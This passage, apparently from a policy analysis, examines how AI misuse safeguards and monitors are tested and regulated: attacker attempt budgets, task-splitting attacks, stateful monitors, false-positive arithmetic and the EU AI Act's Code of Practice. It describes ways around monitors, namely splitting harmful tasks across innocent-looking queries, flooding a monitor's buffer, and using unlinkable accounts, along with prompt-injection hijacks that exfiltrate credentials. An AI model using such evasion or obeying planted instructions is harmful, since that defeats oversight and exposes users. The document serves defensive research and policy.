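Wei and colleagues argue that cybersecurity suits this kind of improvement because attackers can clearly tell whether an attempt worked by checking whether they obtained the program's secret. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon has no such check on whether an answer is right.

Much depends on whether the attacker can start again from the same position. A person who has copied a program onto a laptop can attack it a thousand times, and it will be the same each time. A login page, however, may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and the failed attempts may alert the owner. Wei and colleagues call this second kind of target stateful and count only one attempt against it. The attacker has to practise elsewhere, for instance on a copy of the target, and then succeed on the first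 try. In the study's tests, this practice took more computing because it meant collecting exercises and checking whether each change had helped.

Many real targets fall between the two. A hosted AI model resets with each new session, but its operator may track attempts across sessions. An outsider trying to hijack email assistants can send the same message to a thousand of them, which is much like having a thousand attempts, until one recipient reports it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retry without the developer knowing. The Adaptive Adversaries benchmark assumes the best case for the attacker, in which every session starts fresh and nobody tracks attempts.

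### What current assessments do

The models in some of these experiments are old. CAISI's hijacking tests used a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and the Princeton team's Qwen model is far less capable than models anyone can now download. The 40 percent figure therefore describes one weak agent's improvement and isn't a reliable estimate for current models. The argument about assessment doesn't depend on that figure.

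Testers have allowed repeated attempts in capability tests for some time, but they have not agreed on how many to allow. Wei and colleagues found that earlier cybersecurity assessments allowed 3 attempts in one public benchmark, 12 in OpenAI's tests of its o3 and o4-mini models, and 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers who compare the results without noticing these limits may think a model is more capable when it was only given more attempts.

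In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes a test in which an agent carries out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The report specifies that Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It completed the attack once. Among the models already publicly known to have completed it, the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts.

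This test comes much closer to what Wei and colleagues asked for, but it measures ability and largely leaves out safeguards. The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to find the most those models could do. The network had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Each attempt started from scratch, as with the program on the laptop, although a real company's network would keep the changes made by earlier attempts.

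Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 40 percent, so an attacker might need anywhere from two to nearly forty attempts for an even chance of success. Showing that a risk is small takes many more attempts. A tester who wants to be 95 percent confident that p is below 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes.

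Official guidance is still patchy. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers language models and agents, but its practices are voluntary, and CAISI expected to write separate guidelines for other kinds of test. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, published a best-practice guide that excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and tests of agents. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent agency, NIST, is collecting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much more harm an adversary can do with a system than without it.

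Binding rules have a similar gap. Conley and Chang point out that Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which calls for robustness and cybersecurity testing of high-risk systems, does not specify whether the attacker gets one turn or many.

### Declaring the attacker's budget

A regulator who wants to rely on test results could require developers to declare what resources the simulated attacker could use, what it could remember and what it could change. Otherwise, two developers could report the same 1 percent success rate from very different tests.

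The number of attempts is the most obvious part of the budget. The declaration would have to state this number for each task and whether a failed attempt could lead to a ban. If the tester assumes that bans work, the declaration should also state how many accounts the attacker could use.

The declaration also has to state what the attacker and the defender can remember. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, 15 attempts without a record of earlier ones produced no successes, so a rule that fixed the number of attempts but not the attacker's memory would have allowed the defender a perfect score. A developer whose real product starts every session afresh should not test a version that remembers earlier sessions.

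The computing budget determines how much an attacker can do in preparing and making an attempt. It can be measured in tokens, processor hours or money, and each unit has drawbacks. Money is the easiest to compare with what a criminal might gain, but $36 will buy more computing in a few years than it did in 2025.

Test results depend on the permitted changes to the agent as much as on the model itself. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team used the same open model and wrote its own program around it. Success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points between defending programs and by 23.3 points between attacking ones, so reporting a result with only the model's name is incomplete. For an open-weight model, the permitted changes should include further training, because any user can do it. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have also covered versions of a model that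 someone had trained further, up to a set amount of computing.

A declaration might then state that a program had 100 attempts per task and remembered all of them, while each session it tested started afresh. It might add that the program had $500 of computing and could rewrite the agent's instructions but not retrain the model.

Testers would also need to define what counts as a successful attack. Jain and colleagues found 108 successes in their 945 contests under their main scoring rule and 152 under a broader one. A rule should also require results on harmless tasks, since a model that refuses everything would pass any attack test. One team in the competition did well on both measures, holding attackers to a success rate of 5.7 percent, the lowest of all, while its entries passed 97 percent of harmless tasks on the first try.

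Any fixed limit on attempts is somewhat arbitrary, since 100 is no more meaningful a cutoff than 101, and a developer who knows the limit can tune a model to resist just that many. A limit of one attempt is at least as arbitrary. Results are still comparable if every model is tested with the same limit. Car makers similarly run crash tests at set speeds, which lets buyers compare cars even though real accidents happen at every speed.

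The objection is more serious when a law sets a pass mark for a given budget. Developers can reduce the problem by publishing the success rate at several limits, as in the table above. This takes little extra work, because the same saved contests supply every row. Wei and colleagues suggest that testers keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the results stop improving, and then show that they have done so. That works for measuring ability, because results level off once the agent has solved every exercise it can. It works less well for safeguards, because the chance of a break keeps climbing towards 100 percent as long as p stays above zero and nobody bans the attacker, so the tester has to choose a stopping point.

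For safeguards, a regulator would do better to base the limit on the resources attackers are known to use. Two reference points are the laboratory's 12,000 requests to Claude and the hijacking competition, which had 464 participants, three weeks and a $40,000 prize pool. The regulator could also count the hours an attacker needs. The right figure will differ between products. Strangers can send an email assistant as many messages as they like, while a service that verifies its customers and bans them quickly may be able to justify a smaller number. Nobody can ban users of an open-weight model, so only the attacker's time and money limit the number of attempts.

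## Monitoring a user's whole history instead of each message

A hosted service can limit repeated attempts only if it keeps a record of them. Jain and colleagues got mixed results when they gave the defending model its own memory of the conversation. A stateful monitor instead keeps that memory in a separate program. A benchmark from the University of Pennsylvania tests whether such a monitor can identify users who split up a harmful task. Another, from Oxford, tests whether a monitor can find the point in a session where the harm begins.

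### Tasks that are worth splitting

To test a monitor against task splitting, researchers need tasks that an attacker would bother to split. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that most existing test sets were unsuitable. Some tasks were so easy that a freely downloadable model could do them. Others were so mild that an attacker could ask for them directly, and two Claude models answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in one leading dataset.

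The attacker in their benchmark has two models. A weak one runs on the attacker's own computer and never refuses, while a strong one runs on a company's servers and refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task into innocent-looking questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model assembles the answers. The uplift on a set of tasks T is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack(T) is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak(T) is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model could already do 70 percent of the tasks and the strong model's help raised that to 75 percent, the uplift would be only 5 percentage points.

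The researchers produced suitable questions in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from an existing dataset on hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. This gave 4,800 candidates.
2. Three strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042. Their agreement took the place of an expert's check.
3. Safety-trained Claude models had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
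4. Two weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 questions in biology.

An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, so the starting figure is uncertain, but either way about 1 percent survived.

When the researchers put the 50 questions to GPT-5 directly, it answered 1.3 percent correctly, because it refused nearly all of them and refusals counted as wrong answers. An attacker using an existing method of task splitting got 45.3 percent right, which rose to 50.6 percent after the researchers trained the weak model to split questions better. The best of the other attacks, which tried to persuade GPT-5 not to refuse, reached only 18.7 percent. GPT-5 resisted splitting to some extent, answering only about half of the pieces.

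The contrast between 1 and 50 percent overstates the uplift. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent right, and the weak model scored 28 to 33 percent when it split the questions and answered the pieces itself. GPT-5 therefore added roughly 20 to 25 points. An attacker with a stronger model may gain nothing. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, got 73 percent right both with and without GPT-5's help. Monitoring a hosted model can only prevent harm that an attacker couldn't do with a downloaded one.

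### A buffer of suspicious requests

Both benchmarks score monitors by AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

Brown and colleagues first tried judging each request alone. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks, barely better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76, but real defenders rarely have examples that match the attack so closely.

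The simplest kind of memory is to judge a user's last few dozen requests together. An attacker can defeat it by asking enough harmless questions in between to push the earlier pieces out of view. The researchers' stateful monitor avoids this by choosing what to keep by suspicion instead of date:

1. A classifier scores each request for harm as it arrives.
2. The monitor keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are.
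3. When a new request comes in, a language model reads the stored requests together and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is "harmful", the service refuses that user's later requests.

The team tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. Seeing requests side by side raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard was the judge. It raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model that was worse at judging single requests. A memory therefore seems to help mainly when the judge can work out how the requests fit together.

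An AUC of 0.86 means that the monitor ranks a random attacker above a random harmless user about six times in seven, but it still raised many false alarms. In one test, one in a hundred of an attacker's requests was harmful, and the researchers set the threshold to catch 90 percent of attackers. Only 13 percent of the monitor's flags were right, compared with 1.5 percent when requests were judged one at a time. The paper calls the other 87 percent a false-positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong, which can differ greatly from the share of harmless users who get flagged.

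The harmless users in this test were unusually hard to identify as harmless. Their requests came from splitting up permitted questions about the same sensitive subjects, so they resembled biologists and security engineers more than people asking for cooking recipes. Monitoring might raise fewer false alarms on a general chatbot, though not necessarily on a service for laboratories.

### An inventory of what the user has obtained

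The buffer can miss a necessary piece of an attack, because a piece that looks ordinary gets a low score and is never stored. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes recording what the AI has produced for a user instead of how suspicious the requests were. Experts first list the components of each attack they want to catch. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a page. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's outputs and ticks off any components they contain. The ticks accumulate across sessions, and the monitor flags the user once the list for any one attack is complete enough.

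Of three monitors tested on 336 scenarios, the one that judged each session alone caught 44.6 percent of the attacks. Keeping the user's 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0 percent, and the inventory caught 75.0 percent. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, since the two kinds of memory differed by only 3 percentage points. About 95 percent of each monitor's flags were correct, but the test set had a balanced mix of harmful and harmless scenarios, and this figure would be much lower in real traffic.

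The inventory should be harder to flood than the buffer. When the researchers repeated one session's messages 25 times, the buffer's catch rate fell from 59 to 43 percent, while the inventory's fell from 73 to 66 percent. The buffer's results were erratic, though, and at 15 repetitions it caught more attacks than it had at the start.

One drawback is that the inventory never shrinks. Over two years, a freelance web developer might build login forms, write email templates and set up hosting for a dozen clients, and so collect every component of a phishing kit. The harmless examples in the test were general ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, so they are a weak check on this problem. The method also catches only attacks that an expert has already broken into components.

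Both kinds of memory work only if the service knows which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten policies against attackers whose accounts the service couldn't connect. None of the policies stopped the attacks while wrongly blocking at most 1 percent of similar harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones.

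### The harm window

Even a correct flag may come at the wrong time. Stopping an agent at the first message may interrupt innocent work, but stopping it after the data has gone prevents nothing. The Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues measures this timing using about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, which include split tasks, hijacked agents, harmless controls and sessions in which the agent refuses partway through.

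Each harmful transcript has a harm window. It opens with the agent's first commitment to something harmful (E) and closes with the tool call that completes the attacker's aim (O_exec), so the window is

W = [E, O_exec].

In one 72-message example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, which the benchmark treats as preparation. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. It then collects the passwords employees send back and logs in with them. The window closes at message 68, when the agent mails the stolen data to the attacker. The monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68.

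The AUC does not measure this timing. The researchers score a whole transcript by the highest suspicion score the monitor gave to any message, wherever that message was. A monitor that gave the top score to the opening message of every harmful transcript, and low scores to all harmless ones, would have a perfect AUC of 1 but would always be too early. This is roughly how a monitor can score 0.95 and locate the harm badly. For example, a conversation about a company's staff portal and its employees' email addresses can look suspicious well before the agent does anything wrong.

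The benchmark covers 17 monitor set-ups. The table gives results for four that use the same language model. The "in window" columns give the share of harmful transcripts first flagged inside the harm window, using thresholds that flagged at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor does | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: in window | Hijacked agents: AUC | Hijacked agents: in window |
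|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's newest message alone | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Reads the whole session, judges the intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | no usable threshold |
| Reads the whole session, judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then judges those | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The monitor with the highest AUC on split tasks had the worst timing. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share in the window fell from 43 to 21 percent for the monitor that judged current actions, and from 50 to 38 percent for the one that judged quotes.

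Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and many of those were reasonable. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. Two more were on steps that were already harmful, so the benchmark's label was late, and only one was plainly a mistake. Some of the poor timing also resulted from where the monitor could place a flag. The monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's own messages, the share of its flags that fell in the window rose from 17 to 41 percent. A language model chose the start of each window, and a second model picked the same message in only about two thirds of a sample of 40 transcripts.

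A monitor from the AI company Reflection AI also shows the difference between recognising a harmful session and finding the harm in it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that reads the model's internal computations and carries a running memory through the session. Versions trained with one label per session were better at telling which sessions contained harm, while those trained with a label for each passage were better at finding the harmful passage. A developer that wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment needs to train on passage labels, which are far more detailed.

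### Judging actions instead of content

The monitors in the two middle rows of the table read the same text and differ mainly in what they judge. One rates how malicious the tasks are when taken together, and the other rates what the agent is doing now. This difference had almost no effect on the AUC for split tasks, but it determined whether the monitor worked on hijacked agents.

Every transcript in the hijacking set contains a planted instruction, including the harmless ones, where the agent reads the instruction and ignores it. A monitor that checks only content therefore finds the same malicious text in harmful and harmless transcripts, which differ only in how the agent behaves. Llama Guard 4, a newer version of the classifier in the Pennsylvania study, had a milder form of the same problem, with an AUC of 0.91 on split tasks and 0.80 on hijacked agents. None of its categories of harmful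 content covers an assistant that obeys an instruction its user never gave.

Monitors have similar trouble with refusals. The researchers rewrote harmful transcripts so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models as the judge, the monitor that rated intent still flagged between 82 and 99 percent of these sessions. It often rated the refusal itself as highly suspicious, because a message explaining that a request looks like fraud contains strong evidence of fraud. Monitors that judged actions did better, but most still flagged between 28 and 48 percent, because they had reacted to something earlier in the session.

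Whether it is an error to flag a user whose request was refused depends on what the company does with the flag. Someone who asked for help with fraud may deserve a closer look even after a refusal, and at least one blocked request has led investigators to a wider operation. But the refusal has already stopped the request, and a reviewer who takes the case has less time for cases where the agent complied.

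### What a flag is worth when misuse is rare

Benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so a monitor's flags are less likely to be correct in real use than in testing. Suppose a service has one million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its monitor catches 80 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It then flags 80 malicious accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its 10,079 flags are correct.

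In general, if a share π of accounts is malicious, and the monitor catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the probability that a flagged account is malicious is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Raising the catch rate in the example from 80 to 100 percent adds only 20 correct flags. Cutting the false-positive rate has a much larger effect:

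| False-positive rate | Harmless accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 44% |

The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008 percent for half of the flags to be right. To be 95 percent confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to run about 37,500 harmless accounts through the monitor without a single flag.

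The Oxford monitors fall far short of this. Pramod and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 10 percent, which most set-ups could meet on split tasks. With a limit of 2 percent, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because the monitor gave its highest scores to too many harmless transcripts.

Alfano and colleagues report better figures, which also show how much the false-positive rate depends on who the users are. They set their probe to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a difficult validation set. It flagged 5.4 percent of harmless sessions in similar test data, but only 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A stricter setting reduced that to 0.09 percent. Some language models that read whole sessions flagged none of the 3,217, though their true rate could still be as high as 0.12 percent.

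A company that bans accounts should measure its errors per account, because these rates are per session and an account has many sessions. At 0.56 percent per session, a programmer with 200 sessions a year would have about a two in three chance of at least one false flag if flags were independent. They probably cluster, so that most programmers never get one and a few, whose work resembles an attack, get them repeatedly. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds on whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt hours of legitimate work.

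### Bans, reviews and smaller steps

If the service in the example automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban about 125 harmless customers for each malicious one. Some would appeal, but those who rely on the service for work would lose access in the meantime, and the attackers could open new accounts.

The flags are still useful to human reviewers, because a flagged account is about 80 times as likely to be malicious as an average one. At ten minutes per case, reviewing all 10,079 flagged accounts would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. A large AI company can staff that, provided the monitor doesn't produce a new batch every week.

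But reviewers also make mistakes, so review doesn't remove the problem. Suppose they confirm 90 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the harmless ones. The service then bans 72 malicious accounts and 500 harmless ones. Ten minutes may not be enough to distinguish a criminal from a security tester whose contract the reviewer hasn't seen.

A second automatic check before human review would help more. If a slower, more expensive model caught 90 percent of the malicious accounts among those flagged, and wrongly kept 1 percent of the harmless ones, it would pass on 72 malicious accounts and about 100 harmless ones. Reviewers could then spend hours on each case. With the same error rates as before, they would ban 65 malicious accounts and 5 harmless ones. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The security tester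 looks like an attacker to both, so the second check ought to use different evidence, such as proof of the customer's identity.

Milder responses do less harm when a flag is wrong. The service can hold a single tool call and ask the user to confirm it, which delays a harmless user by a minute. It can switch off one capability, such as scanning outside networks, and leave the rest of the account alone. It can also apply the expensive monitor to that user's next sessions without changing anything the user sees. The choice can depend on what the flag was for. It is reasonable to monitor a user more closely after an early flag on preparation, and to stop an action at once when an agent is flagged as about to copy a customer database. In hijacking cases, asking the user to confirm may solve the problem, because the user never wanted the action.

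### What a legal duty to monitor could demand

This evidence would support a law requiring large providers to check a user's sessions together for the most serious kinds of misuse. Checking them separately missed more than half of the attacks in Isak and Dressman's test. The extra work is modest, since the Pennsylvania monitor stores 30 requests per user and makes one additional model call for each new request. The law would have to specify how long providers may keep those requests and what happens when a customer's contract forbids keeping them.

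The law could also require providers to measure how often they flag harmless users on their own traffic, counting in the same unit they penalise, such as accounts. They would report this rate with the share of test attacks caught at the same threshold. An AUC would not be enough, because it is not tied to a single threshold and does not account for timing. For agents that can take irreversible actions, the law could require providers to show that their checks run before the tool call. In the Oxford benchmark, the typical harm window for a hijacked agent is two messages, so a nightly review of the logs would miss it.

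Regulators could also reasonably require a working appeals process and human review before any permanent ban. At the error rates measured so far, a rule requiring companies to ban every flagged user, or report each one to the police, would mostly affect innocent people.

A duty to detect all misuse, or a fixed percentage of it, would go beyond what anyone can currently do or check. In the example, the company sees 10,079 flags but not the 20 attackers it missed. If it investigated 10,000 accounts at random, it would find one malicious account on average, far too few to estimate the share of attackers it catches. A law also could not fairly hold a company responsible for failing to connect accounts when nothing in its records links them.

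Lawmakers should also be careful about writing a particular design into the rules. If they required monitors to explain their reasoning at length, they would be mandating a design that, with one of the models in the Oxford tests, multiplied the monitor's output by between 38 and 113 and slightly lowered its AUC. A rule that specified a classifier of harmful content would favour the design that fails on hijacked agents.

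Good results on stored attacks are not enough to show compliance. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had got past the model's own defences, and their probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. Even then, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful aims.

A regulator could get a more realistic figure by having testers open accounts on the live service, with the company's agreement but without telling its monitoring team which accounts they are. The testers would spread harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks over several weeks and change their approach each time they were blocked. Because the regulator would know how many test accounts existed, it could count the ones the company missed. It could also run ordinary security and biology work through a second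 set of accounts to see how many the company wrongly stopped.

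## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union may not need a new law to impose some of these duties. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. But the Act has few provisions on the misuse of agents. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't specify whether a developer has to check messages, sessions or accounts.

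### Who owes what

The Act splits responsibility among model providers, system providers and deployers. OpenAI is a model provider because it develops GPT-6 Astra. A company that builds a recruitment agent on that model is a system provider, and an employer that uses the agent is a deployer. One company can have more than one role, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude Code, an agent built on its own models.

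The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could seriously affect the EU market or society, and can spread through products built on those models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

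| Who | Duties that bear on misuse | When authorities can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Article 55: test the model against adversaries, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2026, or 2027 for older models |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Article 9: manage risks, including foreseeable misuse. Article 15: make the system resistant to outside manipulation | December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
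| Deployer of a high-risk system | Article 26: follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs | The same dates |
| Anyone else who builds or uses an agent | No general duty to prevent misuse, only bans on certain harmful practices and some disclosure rules | August 2026 |

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, and must wait until 2027 for models that were already on the market (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

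The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. Coding agents like those in the logs that Talos studied don't clearly fall in any of the eight areas. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would narrow this gap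 somewhat. Under them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act's duties fit some kinds of misuse better than others. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter what they do. This wording fits agent hijacking well, but not a malicious customer, who is authorised to use their own account. Article 9 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to assess foreseeable misuse, but only for risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information.

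### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how a developer can meet Article 55. The signatories listed on the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only this chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list. If these companies offer models with systemic risk in the EU, Article 55 still applies to them, but they must show compliance another way. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

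The table below applies the four questions from the first section to each part of the chapter. "Open" means the chapter leaves the answer to the developer.

| Part of the chapter | Unit it judges | Record it requires | Adversary it assumes | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse scenarios | A risk from the model | Past incidents and near misses | Open | At each full assessment |
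| Adversarial testing | The model, with the tools it is likely to have | Test results, for ten years | As capable as the misusers in the scenarios | At each full assessment |
| Safety mitigations | Open | Open | Someone who tries to talk the model out of refusing, or to retrain it | Open |
| Staged access | The user | Results of monitoring | Unvetted users | Whenever the developer chooses |
| Monitoring after release | The model and the developer's own products | Open | Open | Continuously |
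| Reassessment | The model | A report with a log of changes | Open | At least every six months for leading models |
| Serious incidents | A chain of events | Incident records, for five years | Open | First report in 2 to 15 days |

Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm might happen and decide how many to write and in how much detail. The threshold for these risks is high. The 2025 espionage campaign would plausibly count as a large-scale cyberattack, but the bulk-mail system in the Talos logs probably would not. The chapter uses the phrase "multi-turn interactions" once, under manipulation, to describe a model influencing people over a long exchange. It has no similar wording about people who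 spread a harmful task over many turns.

The testing rules are more demanding. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods and test the model with the kind of tools and surrounding software it is likely to be used with, so testing only chat replies would not be enough for a model that runs agents. They must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the misusers in their scenarios could. A developer can therefore run weaker tests if its scenarios involve a lone amateur rather than a state-backed team.

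Tests of safeguards must include adversarial pressure. Developers must consider whether anyone has already bypassed a safeguard and how likely the safeguard is to become less effective. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations and requires enough computing power for long runs and repeats. It does not specify how many attempts the simulated attacker should make or whether the attacker remembers earlier ones.

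The Code of Practice does define an attacker's budget, but for model theft rather than misuse. It describes an outside attacker comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Defining a budget this way would also work for misuse.

Safety mitigations must be "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter lists eight examples, none of which is compulsory. They include filters on inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, incident-monitoring tools for agents, and staged access, in which a developer starts with vetted users and admits more as monitoring results come in. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

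After release, developers must monitor the model, including in their own products, to find out whether its risks are still acceptable. This is different from catching individual misusers. Developers must consider eleven methods but don't have to adopt any particular one. The methods include bug bounties, searches of known malware and public forums, privacy-preserving logs, and records of people who break the terms of use. With some exceptions, developers must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

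A developer must reassess a model when it has reason to think its earlier safety argument no longer holds. For example, the model may have gained new tools, or customers may have started using it differently. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, the only deadline is "a reasonable amount of time".

One provision could speed this up for multi-turn misuse. In each report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, a developer must list foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. It could name a measurable condition, such as split tasks succeeding in more than 5 percent of its weekly tests, and would have to update the report once that condition was met.

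Incident reporting is the part of the Code that most clearly covers misuse across many sessions and accounts. A full report describes the chain of events, the inputs, any failure of the safeguards and related patterns found through monitoring. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the 2025 espionage campaign counted as a serious breach, Anthropic's first report would have been due about halfway through its ten-day investigation. Such reports can help the authorities and later victims, but they come too late to stop an attack that takes three hours.

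### The argument that the Code suits single requests

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Code's approach to misuse generally appropriate for AI systems but see several problems when it comes to agents. Their argument has three main premises:

1. Content filters, refusals and robustness tests work best when misuse takes the form of one harmful request. They are far less effective when the harm comes from a long series of actions, or from an agent that uses several tools or works with other agents.
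2. Misusers try to avoid detection, and compulsory outside evaluations happen only at set intervals. Evaluators are therefore likely to miss misuse that unfolds over a long period.
3. Limits on access can keep some malicious people out. But after a developer has granted access, these limits give it no control over how people build the model into agents or how those agents behave.

They conclude that the Code offers little guidance on concrete safeguards for agents and relies heavily on monitoring after release and on rules for companies further down the supply chain.

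Their example is an agent that gives people personal advice about money or health. After an outsider hijacks it, the agent still makes helpful suggestions and raises relevant concerns, but over time it steers the user by emphasising certain information, framing options selectively or exploiting moments of vulnerability. Suppose it mentions the same investment fund whenever someone asks about pensions. Everything it says about the fund is true, and it even advises people to compare alternatives. Only someone who read dozens of its conversations would notice that it never mentions the fund's high fees.

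This adviser is hypothetical. The article cites a cruder case, in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out.

The Code's text only partly supports the point about filters. Most of its examples are familiar safeguards, but "monitoring and filtering" inputs and outputs could equally describe a monitor that reads an account's whole history. The Code requires safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure, and a person who splits a task is an adversary. A developer could reply that the chapter's only examples of such pressure are jailbreaking (talking a model out of its refusals) and attacks that retrain the model.

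Full outside evaluations take place at intervals, but the Code also requires developers to monitor continuously and run lighter tests at points they define in advance, such as when they open the model to more users. An evaluation every six months can reveal that a monitor misses split tasks if the evaluators try some. What they test probably matters more than how often they test, although an attacker who finds a new method just after an evaluation may have months to use it.

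Access limits stop working once a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. A developer that hosts its model can still close an account or switch off a capability. But if the customer is a company that has built its own agent, the developer may see only traffic from one business account, without knowing who the end users are. Dozens of life scientists, for example, had access to Claude through one platform's account.

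A hijacked adviser with 50 users probably falls outside the Code's description of harmful manipulation. The description includes persuasion over many turns that people can't reasonably detect, which closely matches the adviser example, but the manipulation has to target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Slanted advice would also be hard to detect, because the monitors that did well on hijacked agents in the Oxford benchmark checked for harmful actions, and such advice may not involve any tool call.

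### Whether the Code already requires monitoring of accounts

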